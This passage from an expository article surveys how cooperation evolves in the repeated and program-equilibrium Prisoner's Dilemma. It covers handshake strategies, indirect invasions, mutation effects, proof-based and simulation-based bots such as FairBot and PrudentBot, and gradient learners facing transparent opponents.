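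- TF1 cooperates twice and then defects. If its opponent has made the same three moves, it cooperates from then on, but it retaliates if the opponent later defects.
- TF2 cooperates once and defects twice when it meets a copy of itself, and the two then cooperate.

TF3 has no handshake. It cooperates with any strategy that cooperates with it, and after a few defections it defects for the rest of the match.

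The next table gives results for populations of 14, in which a neutral mutant would have a 7.1% chance of taking over. Collective Strategy and Fortress4 are library strategies with handshakes. An evolutionary algorithm had trained the automaton in the first row to score well in tournaments.

| Strategy | Handshake | Rank as invader | Rank as resister | Success of a lone mutant against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
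| **Tournament-trained automaton** | none apparent | 1 | below 16 | over 4.2% |
| **Fortress4** | similar to TF2's | 15 | 9 | 2.7% |
| **TF3** | none | 16 | 13 | 4.1% |
| **Collective Strategy** | cooperate, defect | 23 | 1 | 0.2% |
| **TF2** | cooperate, defect, defect | 30 | 3 | 0.5% |
| **TF1** | cooperate, cooperate, defect | 46 | 2 | 0.3% |

As a lone mutant, the tournament-trained automaton took over the population 21% of the time, about three times the neutral rate. DefectBot ranked second at both invading and resisting invasion in populations of two, where it never meets a copy of itself, but fell to 101st at invading and 102nd at resisting in populations of 14.

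### Why good invaders and good resisters differ

A lone mutant meets only residents, so it has to score well against programs unlike itself. Most of the best invaders never defect first but retaliate when others do. Residents mostly meet their own copies, so they can still do well with an opening that provokes other programs, if it also lets them cooperate only with their copies.

For example, suppose matches last 100 rounds with the payoffs used here. Collective Strategy cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. From then on, it cooperates only if its opponent opened the same way and has not defected since. As a mutant among Grim players, it earns 5 from each resident, while the residents earn 200 from one another. As a resident, it earns 198 from each copy of itself, while a lone Grim mutant earns 1 from each resident. The opening handshake lowers the residents' payoff by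 1% and excludes nearly all other strategies from later cooperation.

Grim players also can't keep out other strategies that never defect first. Such a mutant earns the same as the residents, so it takes over as often as a neutral mutant would. Collective Strategy treats these mutants as strangers too.

A useful handshake therefore has to contain a defection, since an opening of only cooperation looks the same as the opening of every strategy that never defects first. Defecting in the first round is risky because some strategies punish that defection especially harshly, and each extra defection lowers the payoff. For these reasons, Knight and colleagues consider the openings of TF1, TF2 and Collective Strategy in some sense optimal.

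Handshakes probably evolved because of how the automata were scored. Strategies trained for high tournament scores did not appear to develop them, whereas TF1 and TF2 each started as half the population and so met their own copies often enough to benefit from a signal. TF3 also started as half the population, but noise changed 1% of moves at random during its training. This may have prevented a handshake from evolving, but TF3 also had fewer states and trained in a smaller population, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

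Noise would make a handshake less reliable. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, two copies of TF1 complete their three-round opening without an error in about 94% of matches. At the same error rate, two Collective Strategy players would go about 50 rounds on average before an accidental defection ended their cooperation for good. Knight and colleagues suggested that handshakes might become brittle under noise but did not test this. They also cited earlier work in which an error-correcting handshake resisted invasion well even with noise.

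None of these tests let the opponents adapt. A library strategy called Handshake accepts the same opening as Collective Strategy but then cooperates whatever happens, so a strategy that gave the opening and then defected could exploit it in every later round. Handshake still ranked sixth as a resister, presumably because few strategies in the library do this. In a population that kept producing new strategies, one that does could eventually appear.

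### Evolution without a fixed list of strategies

Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, allowed any finite automaton to arise by mutation. When players met at random, the populations kept moving back and forth between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more common.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how such a simulation works. Every member of the population starts as a one-state DefectBot. In each generation, the members form random pairs and play a game of uncertain length. The next generation consists of copies of the current members, chosen with probability proportional to payoff. Occasionally a copy mutates by gaining a state, losing a state, changing the action in one state, or changing which state follows another. A series of these mutations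 can turn any automaton into any other.

Their examples have populations of 512 and 1,024 and a mutation probability of one in 10,000. Each round has a three-in-four chance of being followed by another, so games last four rounds on average. The payoffs are the ones used here with 1 added to each, which avoids negative numbers. Average payoffs in both populations rise and fall repeatedly.

Earlier simulations often ended too soon to show whether cooperation would collapse. In David Fogel's 1993 study, cooperation emerged among automata, but most runs lasted only 200 generations. Kristian Lindgren ran simulations for up to 90,000 generations and saw cycles.

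### How an indirect invasion works

Most of these changes happen through what van Veelen and García call indirect invasions. A neutral mutant, which earns exactly as much as the residents, becomes common by drift. A third strategy that could not have invaded the original residents can then exploit the neutral mutant.

In a population of Tit-for-Tat players with a three-in-four chance of another round, each player earns an average of 8 per game on the payoffs used here. A DefectBot mutant earns only 3 from each of them, so it can't invade. But CooperateBot also earns 8, so its share of the population can grow by drift. DefectBot earns 12 from each CooperateBot, so it does better than the residents once CooperateBots exceed five ninths of the population. In a population of 1,024, about one CooperateBot mutant in 570 would have descendants that reached this share by drift alone.

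A population can leave defection in a similar way. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Among DefectBots it always defects, so it is neutral. Now suppose a mutant appears that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its opponent afterwards. The payoffs to the row player over a whole game are:

| | DefectBot | Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | Cooperating mutant |
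|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |
| **Suspicious Tit-for-Tat** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Cooperating mutant** | −1.75 | 5 | 8 |

The mutant loses 1.75 against each DefectBot but gains 5 against each Suspicious Tit-for-Tat player, because it prompts that player to cooperate. It can spread once Suspicious Tit-for-Tat exceeds about 26% of the population. If DefectBot then dies out, the two remaining strategies settle at a ratio of five cooperating mutants to one Suspicious Tit-for-Tat player. Everyone then earns 7.5 per game, close to the 8 they would earn under full cooperation.

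In this example, drift has less far to go to end defection than to end cooperation. But how long each change takes also depends on how easily mutation produces the strategies it requires. Changing only the action in Tit-for-Tat's second state turns it into CooperateBot, whereas a one-state DefectBot has to gain a cooperating state and the right transitions to become Suspicious Tit-for-Tat.

### Why no strategy wins permanently

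*In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that paths like these exist beyond the two examples. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, if another round is likely enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can create an advantage for some other strategy. This includes equilibria in which a finite number of strategies coexist.

Cooperative equilibria are vulnerable to mutants that look the same but have lost the ability to punish. Mutants can also undermine defection, because they can become willing to reciprocate cooperation without ever having to do so.

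Even where an indirect invasion is possible, mutation might produce it too rarely to matter. García and van Veelen checked this by tracking which strategies made up at least 90% of the population and recording how the population moved from one equilibrium to another. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. In smaller populations, mutants that earn less than the residents more often spread by chance.

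They also tested whether the strategies that became common were equilibria. They used an algorithm to compute the most that any opponent could earn against each automaton. An automaton that earned this much against a copy of itself was in equilibrium with itself. Large populations spent almost all their time at such equilibria, but they didn't settle on a single one, and the level of cooperation differed between equilibria.

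The findings allow different views of how much cooperation to expect. Van Veelen and Garcia (2010), in *In and Out of Equilibrium*, concluded that populations would on average be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative. Two years later, van Veelen and colleagues stressed that reciprocity alone does not produce high levels of cooperation.

Rare mistakes in play do not necessarily stop the turnover. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem assumes that players notice a difference in payoff no matter how unlikely the mistake that causes it. But in a finite population, drift can overwhelm a very small difference. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that extremely small error rates have an extremely small effect on which strategies evolve.

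### Longer games, assortment and leaving

With the payoffs used here, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least one third. Above that level, the paths that destroy cooperation also become possible.

Van Veelen and colleagues found that even a small amount of assortment greatly increased cooperation in repeated games, bringing it to high levels through strategies that reciprocate.

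However, too many repeated rounds can reduce cooperation when assortment is already strong enough to make it very likely, according to *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a summary from the Max Planck Society. Reciprocity can protect defectors as well as cooperators from invasion.

Players can also create assortment by leaving bad partners. Graser and colleagues compared simulations with and without this option, in populations of 100 with about one mutation for every 250 rounds of selection. They varied the ratio of benefit to cost from 1 to 6 and the chance of another round from 1% to 95%. Averaged over these settings, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave.

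This is surprising, because leaving also lets defectors escape punishment. If everyone cooperated from the first round, a mutant could defect, leave and repeat this with a new partner, earning 3 every round while the residents earned at most 2. Every equilibrium with cooperation must therefore start with at least one round of mutual defection, which makes it unprofitable to exploit one new partner after another. Opening defections play a different role in TF1's handshake.

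Leaving helps cooperation in two ways. Cooperators stay together, so players looking for a new partner are disproportionately defectors, who end up meeting one another. Leaving also gives a population another way to move from defection to cooperation. A mutant that defects and leaves after every round is neutral among DefectBots. If it becomes common, a second mutant can defect once, stay, and cooperate with any partner who has also stayed. Staying then serves as a signal that doesn't lower a player's payoff, and this works even when another round is unlikely.

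### The supply of mutations

The turnover depends on which mutants arrive and in what order, so the mutation process affects how much cooperation evolves. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, isolated this effect using eight strategies, each defined by its first move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection. In one version, any strategy could mutate into any other with equal probability, while in the other, a mutation changed only one of these three choices.

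When mutations to every strategy were equally likely, Tit-for-Tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths. When mutations changed one choice at a time, that range shrank sharply, and DefectBot became the most common strategy under much weaker selection. DefectBot differs from Tit-for-Tat in two choices, so a single mutation could no longer turn DefectBot into Tit-for-Tat.

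When García and Traulsen swapped the places of two strategies in the network of possible mutations, the most common strategy under strong selection was one that defects once and then always cooperates. They also proved that when two strategies compete, a large enough imbalance in mutation can outweigh any disadvantage in payoff, unless selection is infinitely strong.

The overall mutation rate also affects how much cooperation evolves. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) explain that researchers often assume mutations are extremely rare, so that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next appears. A formula then gives the mutant's chance of taking over, which makes simulations many orders of magnitude faster. With rare mutations and strategies that remember one round, high cooperation requires the benefit of cooperating to be more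 than twice the cost. At intermediate mutation rates, they found high cooperation even when the benefit was barely larger than the cost. One reason is that constant mutation keeps the population diverse, which makes defection less stable.

Even more mutation can have the opposite effect. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, evolved 1,024 players on a grid. Five genes set each player's probability of cooperating, one for the first move and four for the possible outcomes of the previous round. The players evolved to cooperate at a mutation rate of 0.5% per gene and to defect at 5%, with the switch near 2.5%. When the experimenters changed the rate during a run, the population soon shifted to the behavior typical of the new rate.

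Iliopoulos and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about future opponents. Frequent mutations make a player's neighbours less likely to share its strategy, and replacing players more often has a similar effect. Cooperation survived at higher mutation rates when players remembered two rounds instead of one, because they could then learn more about an opponent from past moves.

### Past moves and source code

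García and van Veelen argue that greater intelligence would not end the turnover. They expect the turnover to affect any kind of machine, including Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. But in their model, even the most powerful machine has access only to past moves.

An exact-copy program reads its opponent's code and defects against every altered copy of itself, including one that has mutated into a CooperateBot. Such a mutant is therefore not neutral, so the first step of an indirect invasion fails. A conditional cooperator that cooperates with CooperateBot lacks this protection.

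Programs that read each other's code also don't need to defect in the opening to recognize their copies. But exact-copy programs share some of the weakness of TF1 and Collective Strategy as invaders. A lone exact-copy program in a population of conditional cooperators defects against them, and they defect in return. It earns 0 while they earn 2 from each other, so a program that is very hard to dislodge may still fail to replace other cooperators.

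The supply of mutations could be a much greater obstacle for programs than for automata. Every small change to an automaton produces another working strategy, whereas many changes to a program's text stop it from running. In the Moran process with 100 members, an exact-copy program is about 4 × 10²⁷ times as likely to take over a population of DefectBots as a DefectBot is to take over a population of exact-copy programs. A population limited to these two programs would still spend most of its time defecting if mutation turned exact-copy programs into DefectBots more than 4 × 10²⁷ times as often as it did the opposite. That ratio is plausible if a mutation has to write new code at random, since the chance of getting just 14 printable characters right is about one in 5 × 10²⁷. Mutations that copied and rearranged working pieces of code could have far better odds.

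## Programs that cooperate by proof or simulation

An exact-copy program only compares its opponent's code with its own, whereas a conditional cooperator uses the code to work out whether the opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if so. The two programs' code therefore doesn't have to match. But the opponent may be doing the same, and two programs that simply run each other never finish, like Binmore's perfectly rational machines. A program can avoid this by searching for a proof about its opponent, or by running its opponent in a way that is guaranteed to stop.

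### Cooperating on proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed a program called FairBot, which grew out of unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev:

```
search for a proof that the opponent cooperates with me
if the search finds one:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

The proofs start from Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These axioms can describe programs because numbers can encode a program's text and every step it takes. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

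When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but they cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that whenever the axioms prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" for a particular statement *P*, they also prove *P* itself. The axioms can't prove that implication for every statement, though it sounds trivial, because they can't establish their own reliability.

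Suppose Anne and Bob each submit a FairBot, perhaps in different wordings:

1. If there is a proof that Anne's program cooperates, Bob's program finds it and cooperates. The same holds with the names swapped.
2. A proof that both programs cooperate would also prove that each one does. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so the axioms prove it.
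4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove that both programs cooperate.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself.

Step 4 rests on Löb's argument, which uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as Howard's program quotes itself. Let *L* be the sentence "if *L* has a proof, then *P*". Suppose *L* has a proof. A computer can check that proof, so the axioms also prove that *L* has one, and combining this with *L* gives a proof of *P*. By the theorem's assumption, *P* is then true. So if *L* has a proof, then *P*, which is what *L* states. This reasoning is therefore a proof of *L*, and because *L* has a proof, *P* follows. The argument has a fixed number of steps, so the two FairBots avoid an endless regress.

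The FairBots cooperate because they look for proofs of cooperation. If each program instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, then by the same argument the two programs prove that they will both defect, even though this rule sounds more generous.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when this program, called CupodBot, meets DupocBot, a FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* settles the question by symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and loses 1.

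The limit on length is necessary because no method can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a version of Löb's theorem still holds when proof length is limited. Two DupocBots cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. If the limit is too low, DupocBot defects against everyone, including its copies. Most of its code could therefore drift through a population of DefectBots before a mutation raised the limit enough for it to cooperate.

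Critch and colleagues note that even a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters, though surely fewer than a billion (about 200,000 pages). Their simplest program looks for a proof by trying every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, which no computer could finish for proofs of a useful length. A practical program would need a much better way to search.

In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld described a program with an easier proof. The program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it meets a copy of itself, both halves of that statement are equivalent, so the proof is very short and doesn't need Löb's theorem. The program is still safe from exploitation, because if it cooperates, the statement it proved is true, so its opponent cooperates too.

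Programs that cooperate by proof don't need identical text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots cooperate even if they use different programming languages and, in many cases, different axioms. In a population split equally among ten wordings of the same program, programs that cooperate only with exact copies earn 0.2 on average, while FairBots earn 2. A new FairBot among DefectBots can also cooperate with every FairBot already present, not only with its own descendants.

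### Cooperating by simulation

In *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no logic:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program on my own text
    do what it does
```

When two of these programs meet, each usually runs the other, which usually runs the first again. Each program in this chain has a probability ε of cooperating without running anything, so the chain eventually ends. The last program cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so the two players always cooperate.

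The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01. Filan found this wasteful because the programs go back and forth without gaining any information. Oesterheld replied that a program could detect this pattern in advance and skip most of the computation.

With a smaller ε, the program computes more but is exploited less. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it loses ε on average and DefectBot earns 3ε. An opponent that cooperates with probability *q* receives cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q* and earns 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q* on average, so it earns the most by always cooperating if ε is below 2/3. But among DefectBots, the simulating program spreads only if its share of the population exceeds ε/(2 − 2ε), which is about 0.5% if ε is 0.01. FairBot has no such threshold if searching for proofs doesn't reduce its payoff.

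Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation because a program can run an opponent that it could prove very little about, such as a large neural network. They focus on games with more than two players. If each program has to run two others, every simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, so for small ε the number of simulations grows exponentially. They solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same point.

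Programs that use proof and programs that use simulation also cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld proved. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too. FairBot can prove this, and Löb's theorem then leads to mutual cooperation as it does between two FairBots. The next table gives the row program's average payoffs:

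| | Exact-copy program | FairBot | Simulating program | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy program** | 2 | 0 | 3ε | 3 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Simulating program** | −ε | 2 | 2 | 2 | −ε |
| **CooperateBot** | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 | 3ε | 3 | 0 |

FairBots and simulating programs form one large group of cooperators, while exact-copy programs defect against both.

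### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

The group is also open to CooperateBot. Unlike an exact-copy program, FairBot is only neutrally stable, so CooperateBots can spread among FairBots by drift.

If CooperateBots make up a share *x* of such a population, a rare DefectBot earns 3*x* while everyone else earns 2, so it can invade once *x* is more than 2/3. In a population of *N*, the descendants of a single CooperateBot reach that share by drift alone with a probability of about 1.5/*N*, or about 1 in 67 when *N* is 100. Mutations in automata undermine cooperation in the repeated game by the same indirect route.

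If reading is free, the DefectBots' success in the replicator model is temporary. They eliminate the CooperateBots they live on, after which FairBots again earn more than DefectBots. Let *y* be the share of DefectBots and *z* the share of FairBots. CooperateBots then earn 2 − 3*y* on average, DefectBots earn 3*x* and FairBots earn 2 − 2*y*. It follows from the replicator equation that this quantity never changes:

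*x*/*z* + *y*/*z* − 2 ln(*x*/*z*)

One can use it to calculate how a population responds to a few DefectBots:

| CooperateBots at the start | Highest share of DefectBots | CooperateBots at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 56% |
| 90% | 65% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% | almost none |

In the last case, FairBots still make up only about 1% of the population when DefectBots peak. A small population could easily lose its FairBots by chance at that point, leaving only DefectBots.

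Exact-copy programs can use the same opening and keep what they gain. Like DefectBots, they earn 3 from CooperateBots and 0 from FairBots, so they too can invade once CooperateBots exceed 2/3. But they also earn 2 from each other. If *y* is now the share of exact-copy programs, the constant quantity is

(*x*/*z*)²(*y*/*z* − 1) + ⅓(*x*/*z*)³

If CooperateBots start above three quarters of the population, a few exact-copy programs with the same text eventually replace everything else. Below that level, FairBots recover. Drift among FairBots can therefore lead to lasting cooperation, but only among programs with identical text.

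### When reading has a cost

Searching for proofs and running other programs take time, which may be limited. Filan entered a tournament of short JavaScript programs in which any program that ran too long was disqualified. Many entries just checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular string, and Filan thought such checks were better than nothing.

Suppose that reading the opponent lowers a conditional cooperator's payoff by a small amount *k* per meeting, while CooperateBot and DefectBot don't read. CooperateBot then does better than the conditional cooperators around it, so it spreads by selection instead of waiting for drift. The average payoffs are:

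- CooperateBot: 2 − 3*y*
- DefectBot: 3*x*
- Conditional cooperator: 2 − 2*y* − *k*

CooperateBots and conditional cooperators earn the same if the share of DefectBots, *y*, equals *k*. DefectBots then earn the same as both if the share of CooperateBots, *x*, is 2/3 − *k*, which leaves conditional cooperators with a share of 1/3. At these shares every program earns 2 − 3*k*, so the shares stay constant. If *k* is 0.02, the population is 64.7% CooperateBots, 2% DefectBots and 33.3% conditional cooperators, and programs still earn 1.94 on average.

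But the mixture is unstable. The replicator equation gives

d/d*t* ln(*x*/*z*) = *k* − *y*

d/d*t* ln(*y*/*z*) = 3*x* + 2*y* − 2 + *k*

For small changes in the two logarithms, these equations produce a matrix with trace 2*k*/3 and determinant *k*(2/3 − *k*). Both are positive if *k* is between 0 and 2/3, so any small departure from the mixture grows. If *k* is 0.02, the shares spiral outwards. Each turn takes about 55 units of time and is about 45% wider than the last. DefectBots become very rare while there are too few CooperateBots to exploit. By the time DefectBots recover, CooperateBots have become too common, so the next collapse is worse.

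The shares can't settle into a regular cycle either. In a plot of the two logarithms against each other, any area of starting points expands at the rate 2*yz*, which is positive whenever all three programs are present. A closed cycle would enclose an area that stays the same size. The population must therefore approach a state in which at least one program has almost disappeared. CooperateBots can invade a population of conditional cooperators, and DefectBots can invade a population of CooperateBots. But among DefectBots, a rare CooperateBot loses 1 per meeting and a rare conditional cooperator loses *k*. With these three programs, universal defection is the only attractor, meaning the only state to which a population returns after every small disturbance.

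This conclusion assumes there is no mutation. If mutation replaces programs at a constant rate *m* with one of the three chosen at random, the steady supply of DefectBots stops CooperateBots from becoming too common. The mixed state becomes stable once *m* exceeds roughly 2*k*² (about 0.0008 if *k* is 0.02), although a population of mostly DefectBots also remains stable.

### Programs that exploit unconditional cooperators

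A conditional cooperator could protect itself by defecting against CooperateBot. In the 1992 book *Artificial Morality*, the philosopher Peter Danielson proposed a "reciprocal cooperator" that cooperates only if its cooperation is necessary and sufficient for the other player's. CooperateBot would cooperate anyway, so a reciprocal cooperator defects against it.

Barasz and colleagues built a program with a similar aim, called PrudentBot:

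```
if I can prove that the opponent cooperates with me
and I can prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against CooperateBot. The check on DefectBot is essential to this result. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how its opponent treats it. FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with it, so it has to check how they treat another program to tell them apart.

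Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a joke about the common cold. They say a cold virus cooperates with you, because it could mutate and put you in hospital but almost never does, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. Oesterheld is less sure that programs should always exploit CooperateBot. An opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploited CooperateBot would then lose the other program's cooperation.

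Even a few PrudentBots help keep CooperateBots out. If a share *p* of the population are PrudentBots and the rest are FairBots, a rare CooperateBot earns 2 − 3*p*, while the others earn 2 − *k*. CooperateBots therefore spread only if *p* is less than *k*/3, which is about 0.7% if *k* is 0.02.

Once the CooperateBots have gone, however, PrudentBot earns no more than FairBot and can disappear by drift. If its additional proof also lowers its payoff, selection replaces it with FairBot, which proves less. CooperateBots then do better than FairBots because they prove nothing, and PrudentBots do better than CooperateBots because they exploit them. The same calculation as before shows that these three programs also cycle in widening swings, repeatedly giving DefectBots a chance to invade.

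PrudentBot's test also lets through some programs that other defectors can exploit. For example, a program might defect only if its opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's, and cooperate with everyone else. This program passes both parts of the test, so it earns the same as the PrudentBots around it and can spread by drift. Once it makes up more than 2/3 of the population, a DefectBot with one extra comment in its text can invade.

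To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, a practical PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. This requires knowing that the axioms don't lead to a contradiction, which Kurt Gödel showed can't be proved from the axioms themselves. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot assume that the axioms are consistent when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot.

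Logicians don't know whether a proof that a length-limited search fails can be about as short as the proofs the search covers. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a PrudentBot with the same limit for all its searches cooperates with itself and with DupocBot if such short proofs exist, and defects against both if they don't.

Simulation avoids this problem but introduces another. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent twice, once against itself and once against DefectBot. It cooperates if the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. But a copy of the program cooperates with DefectBot by chance with probability ε, and so sometimes looks like a CooperateBot. If *P* is the probability that two copies cooperate, then

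*P* = ε + (1 − ε)²*P*

which gives *P* = 1/(2 − ε), or only about one half. Running the opponent against DefectBot twice, and accepting it if it defects at least once, raises this to 99% if ε is 0.01. CooperateBot still fails that test because it never defects.

### A selection experiment with eight programs

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* tests selection among a wider range of programs, with the payoffs used here. The base library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate how the opponent treats others:

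- TitForTatBot treats its opponent as the opponent treats CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with one other test program.

The library has 21 extreme equilibria, and all the others are mixtures of these. They fall into three separate groups. Players always cooperate in the 16 equilibria of the first group and always defect in the four of the second. The third group is a single equilibrium that mixes CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, in which both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 meetings.

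DupocBot has a share of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them. One of the extreme equilibria is two thirds CooperateBots and one third DupocBots, the point where DefectBot starts to do as well as they do. TitForTatBot also needs protection, because OBot exploits it. OBot does as well as the other programs in a population of two thirds TitForTatBots and one third DupocBots.

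All 1,000 replicator simulations with these eight programs ended in full cooperation, but the surviving programs varied between runs. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 runs, and DupocBot was the only survivor in eight runs. DupocBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100%.

Conditional cooperators can win from many starting points in these simulations, but the simulations leave out processes that threaten them later. Once only cooperators remain, they all earn 2 and their shares stop changing. In a finite population, those shares would keep drifting, possibly past the point where DefectBot or OBot could invade. Reading an opponent's code doesn't lower a program's payoff in the simulations, so CooperateBot has no advantage over DupocBot. The eight-program library also has no exact-copy program that could take over after the drift, and mutation never adds one.

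The library doesn't include PrudentBot either. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot would defect against PrudentBot. Where TitForTatBots are common, a program that exploits CooperateBots can therefore lose more from TitForTatBots' defection than it gains from the exploitation.

### Partial knowledge of the opponent

In another experiment, the programs don't see their opponent's code. Each receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. It works out which of them it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is high enough. The total it requires is its level of caution. Transparency is the average fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes.

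For the eight-program library, full cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. With a caution level of 0.8 and information based on how similarly programs behave, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 there is a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The next table gives the lowest transparency at which this happens, for information based on similar behaviour and on similar code:

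| Caution | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below these levels the populations almost always end in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges they cycle instead, with mutual cooperation in about a fifth of meetings. The single threshold depends on the assumption that short proofs of failed searches don't exist. Without that assumption, cooperation at high levels of caution can appear, disappear and reappear as transparency rises.

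Cooperation also appears suddenly in Levine and Pesendorfer's model, when recognition becomes more than two thirds accurate. But the programs in this experiment ignore how common each program is. A program that gets vague information assigns DefectBot the same probability whether the population has no DefectBots or is full of them. Programs that learned from their population might therefore need less transparency to cooperate when defectors are rare, and more when defectors are common.

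The content of the information matters as well as the amount. Suppose that for any program a player might submit, there is another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player wants. The paper proves that if this is true for both players, programs that don't randomise can be in equilibrium only if they both defect. A player could gain by replacing any cooperating program with a defector that looks the same, because the opponent's program would act as before.

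## Programs improved by learning algorithms and language models

Random mutation is a poor way to write a program that reads its opponent, because most random changes to a program's code break it. Learning algorithms and language models rely less on luck. A learning algorithm calculates which small change to a program would raise its payoff, then makes that change. A language model can write a complete working program and revise it after seeing how it performed. Either could find cooperative programs much faster than mutation, as long as a series of improvements leads to them.

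### Learning against a transparent opponent

Many learning algorithms adjust a program's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They follow the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the payoff fastest. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested such learners in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were the ones used here, multiplied by ten and with 10 added. Each learner adjusted four probabilities:

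- the probability of simulating the opponent before acting, which could not exceed 99.9%
- the probability of cooperating without a simulation
- the probability of cooperating after the simulated opponent cooperates
- the probability of cooperating after the simulated opponent defects

One possible setting is very close to Oesterheld's simulating program, which nearly always runs its opponent and copies the result. But simple gradient learners, which treat the opponent as fixed, never found this setting and always ended in mutual defection.

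Suppose Anne's policy cooperates with probability *p* and Bob's with probability *q*, so Anne earns 3*q* − *p*. Bob's responsiveness, *r*, is the probability that he simulates Anne multiplied by how much more often he cooperates when the simulated Anne cooperates than when she defects. If Anne raises *p* by 0.1, *q* rises by 0.1*r*, so she gains by cooperating more only if *r* is above 1/3. Learners that start with random settings hardly respond to each other, so both learn to defect.

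Simple learners also fail to sustain existing cooperation. Hutter started some of them close to Oesterheld's program, with a responsiveness of about 0.86. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. While Bob is responsive, Anne gains by cooperating more, which she can do by simulating less and forgiving more. Nothing rewards her for keeping her cooperation conditional. Once her own responsiveness falls below 1/3, Bob gains by defecting. CooperateBots undermine a population of FairBots in much the same way, but they spread by drift, whereas here the gradient points towards unconditional cooperation.

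This result also matters for evolution. A rare mutant with slightly different parameters earns its payoff against the current residents, so selection among small mutations favours the same changes as simple gradient learning.

Hutter got a very different result from two algorithms that take the opponent's learning into account. One, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), estimates the opponent's next parameter adjustment and how it depends on the learner's own parameters. Anne then has a reason to stay responsive, because her responsiveness makes Bob's next adjustment more cooperative.

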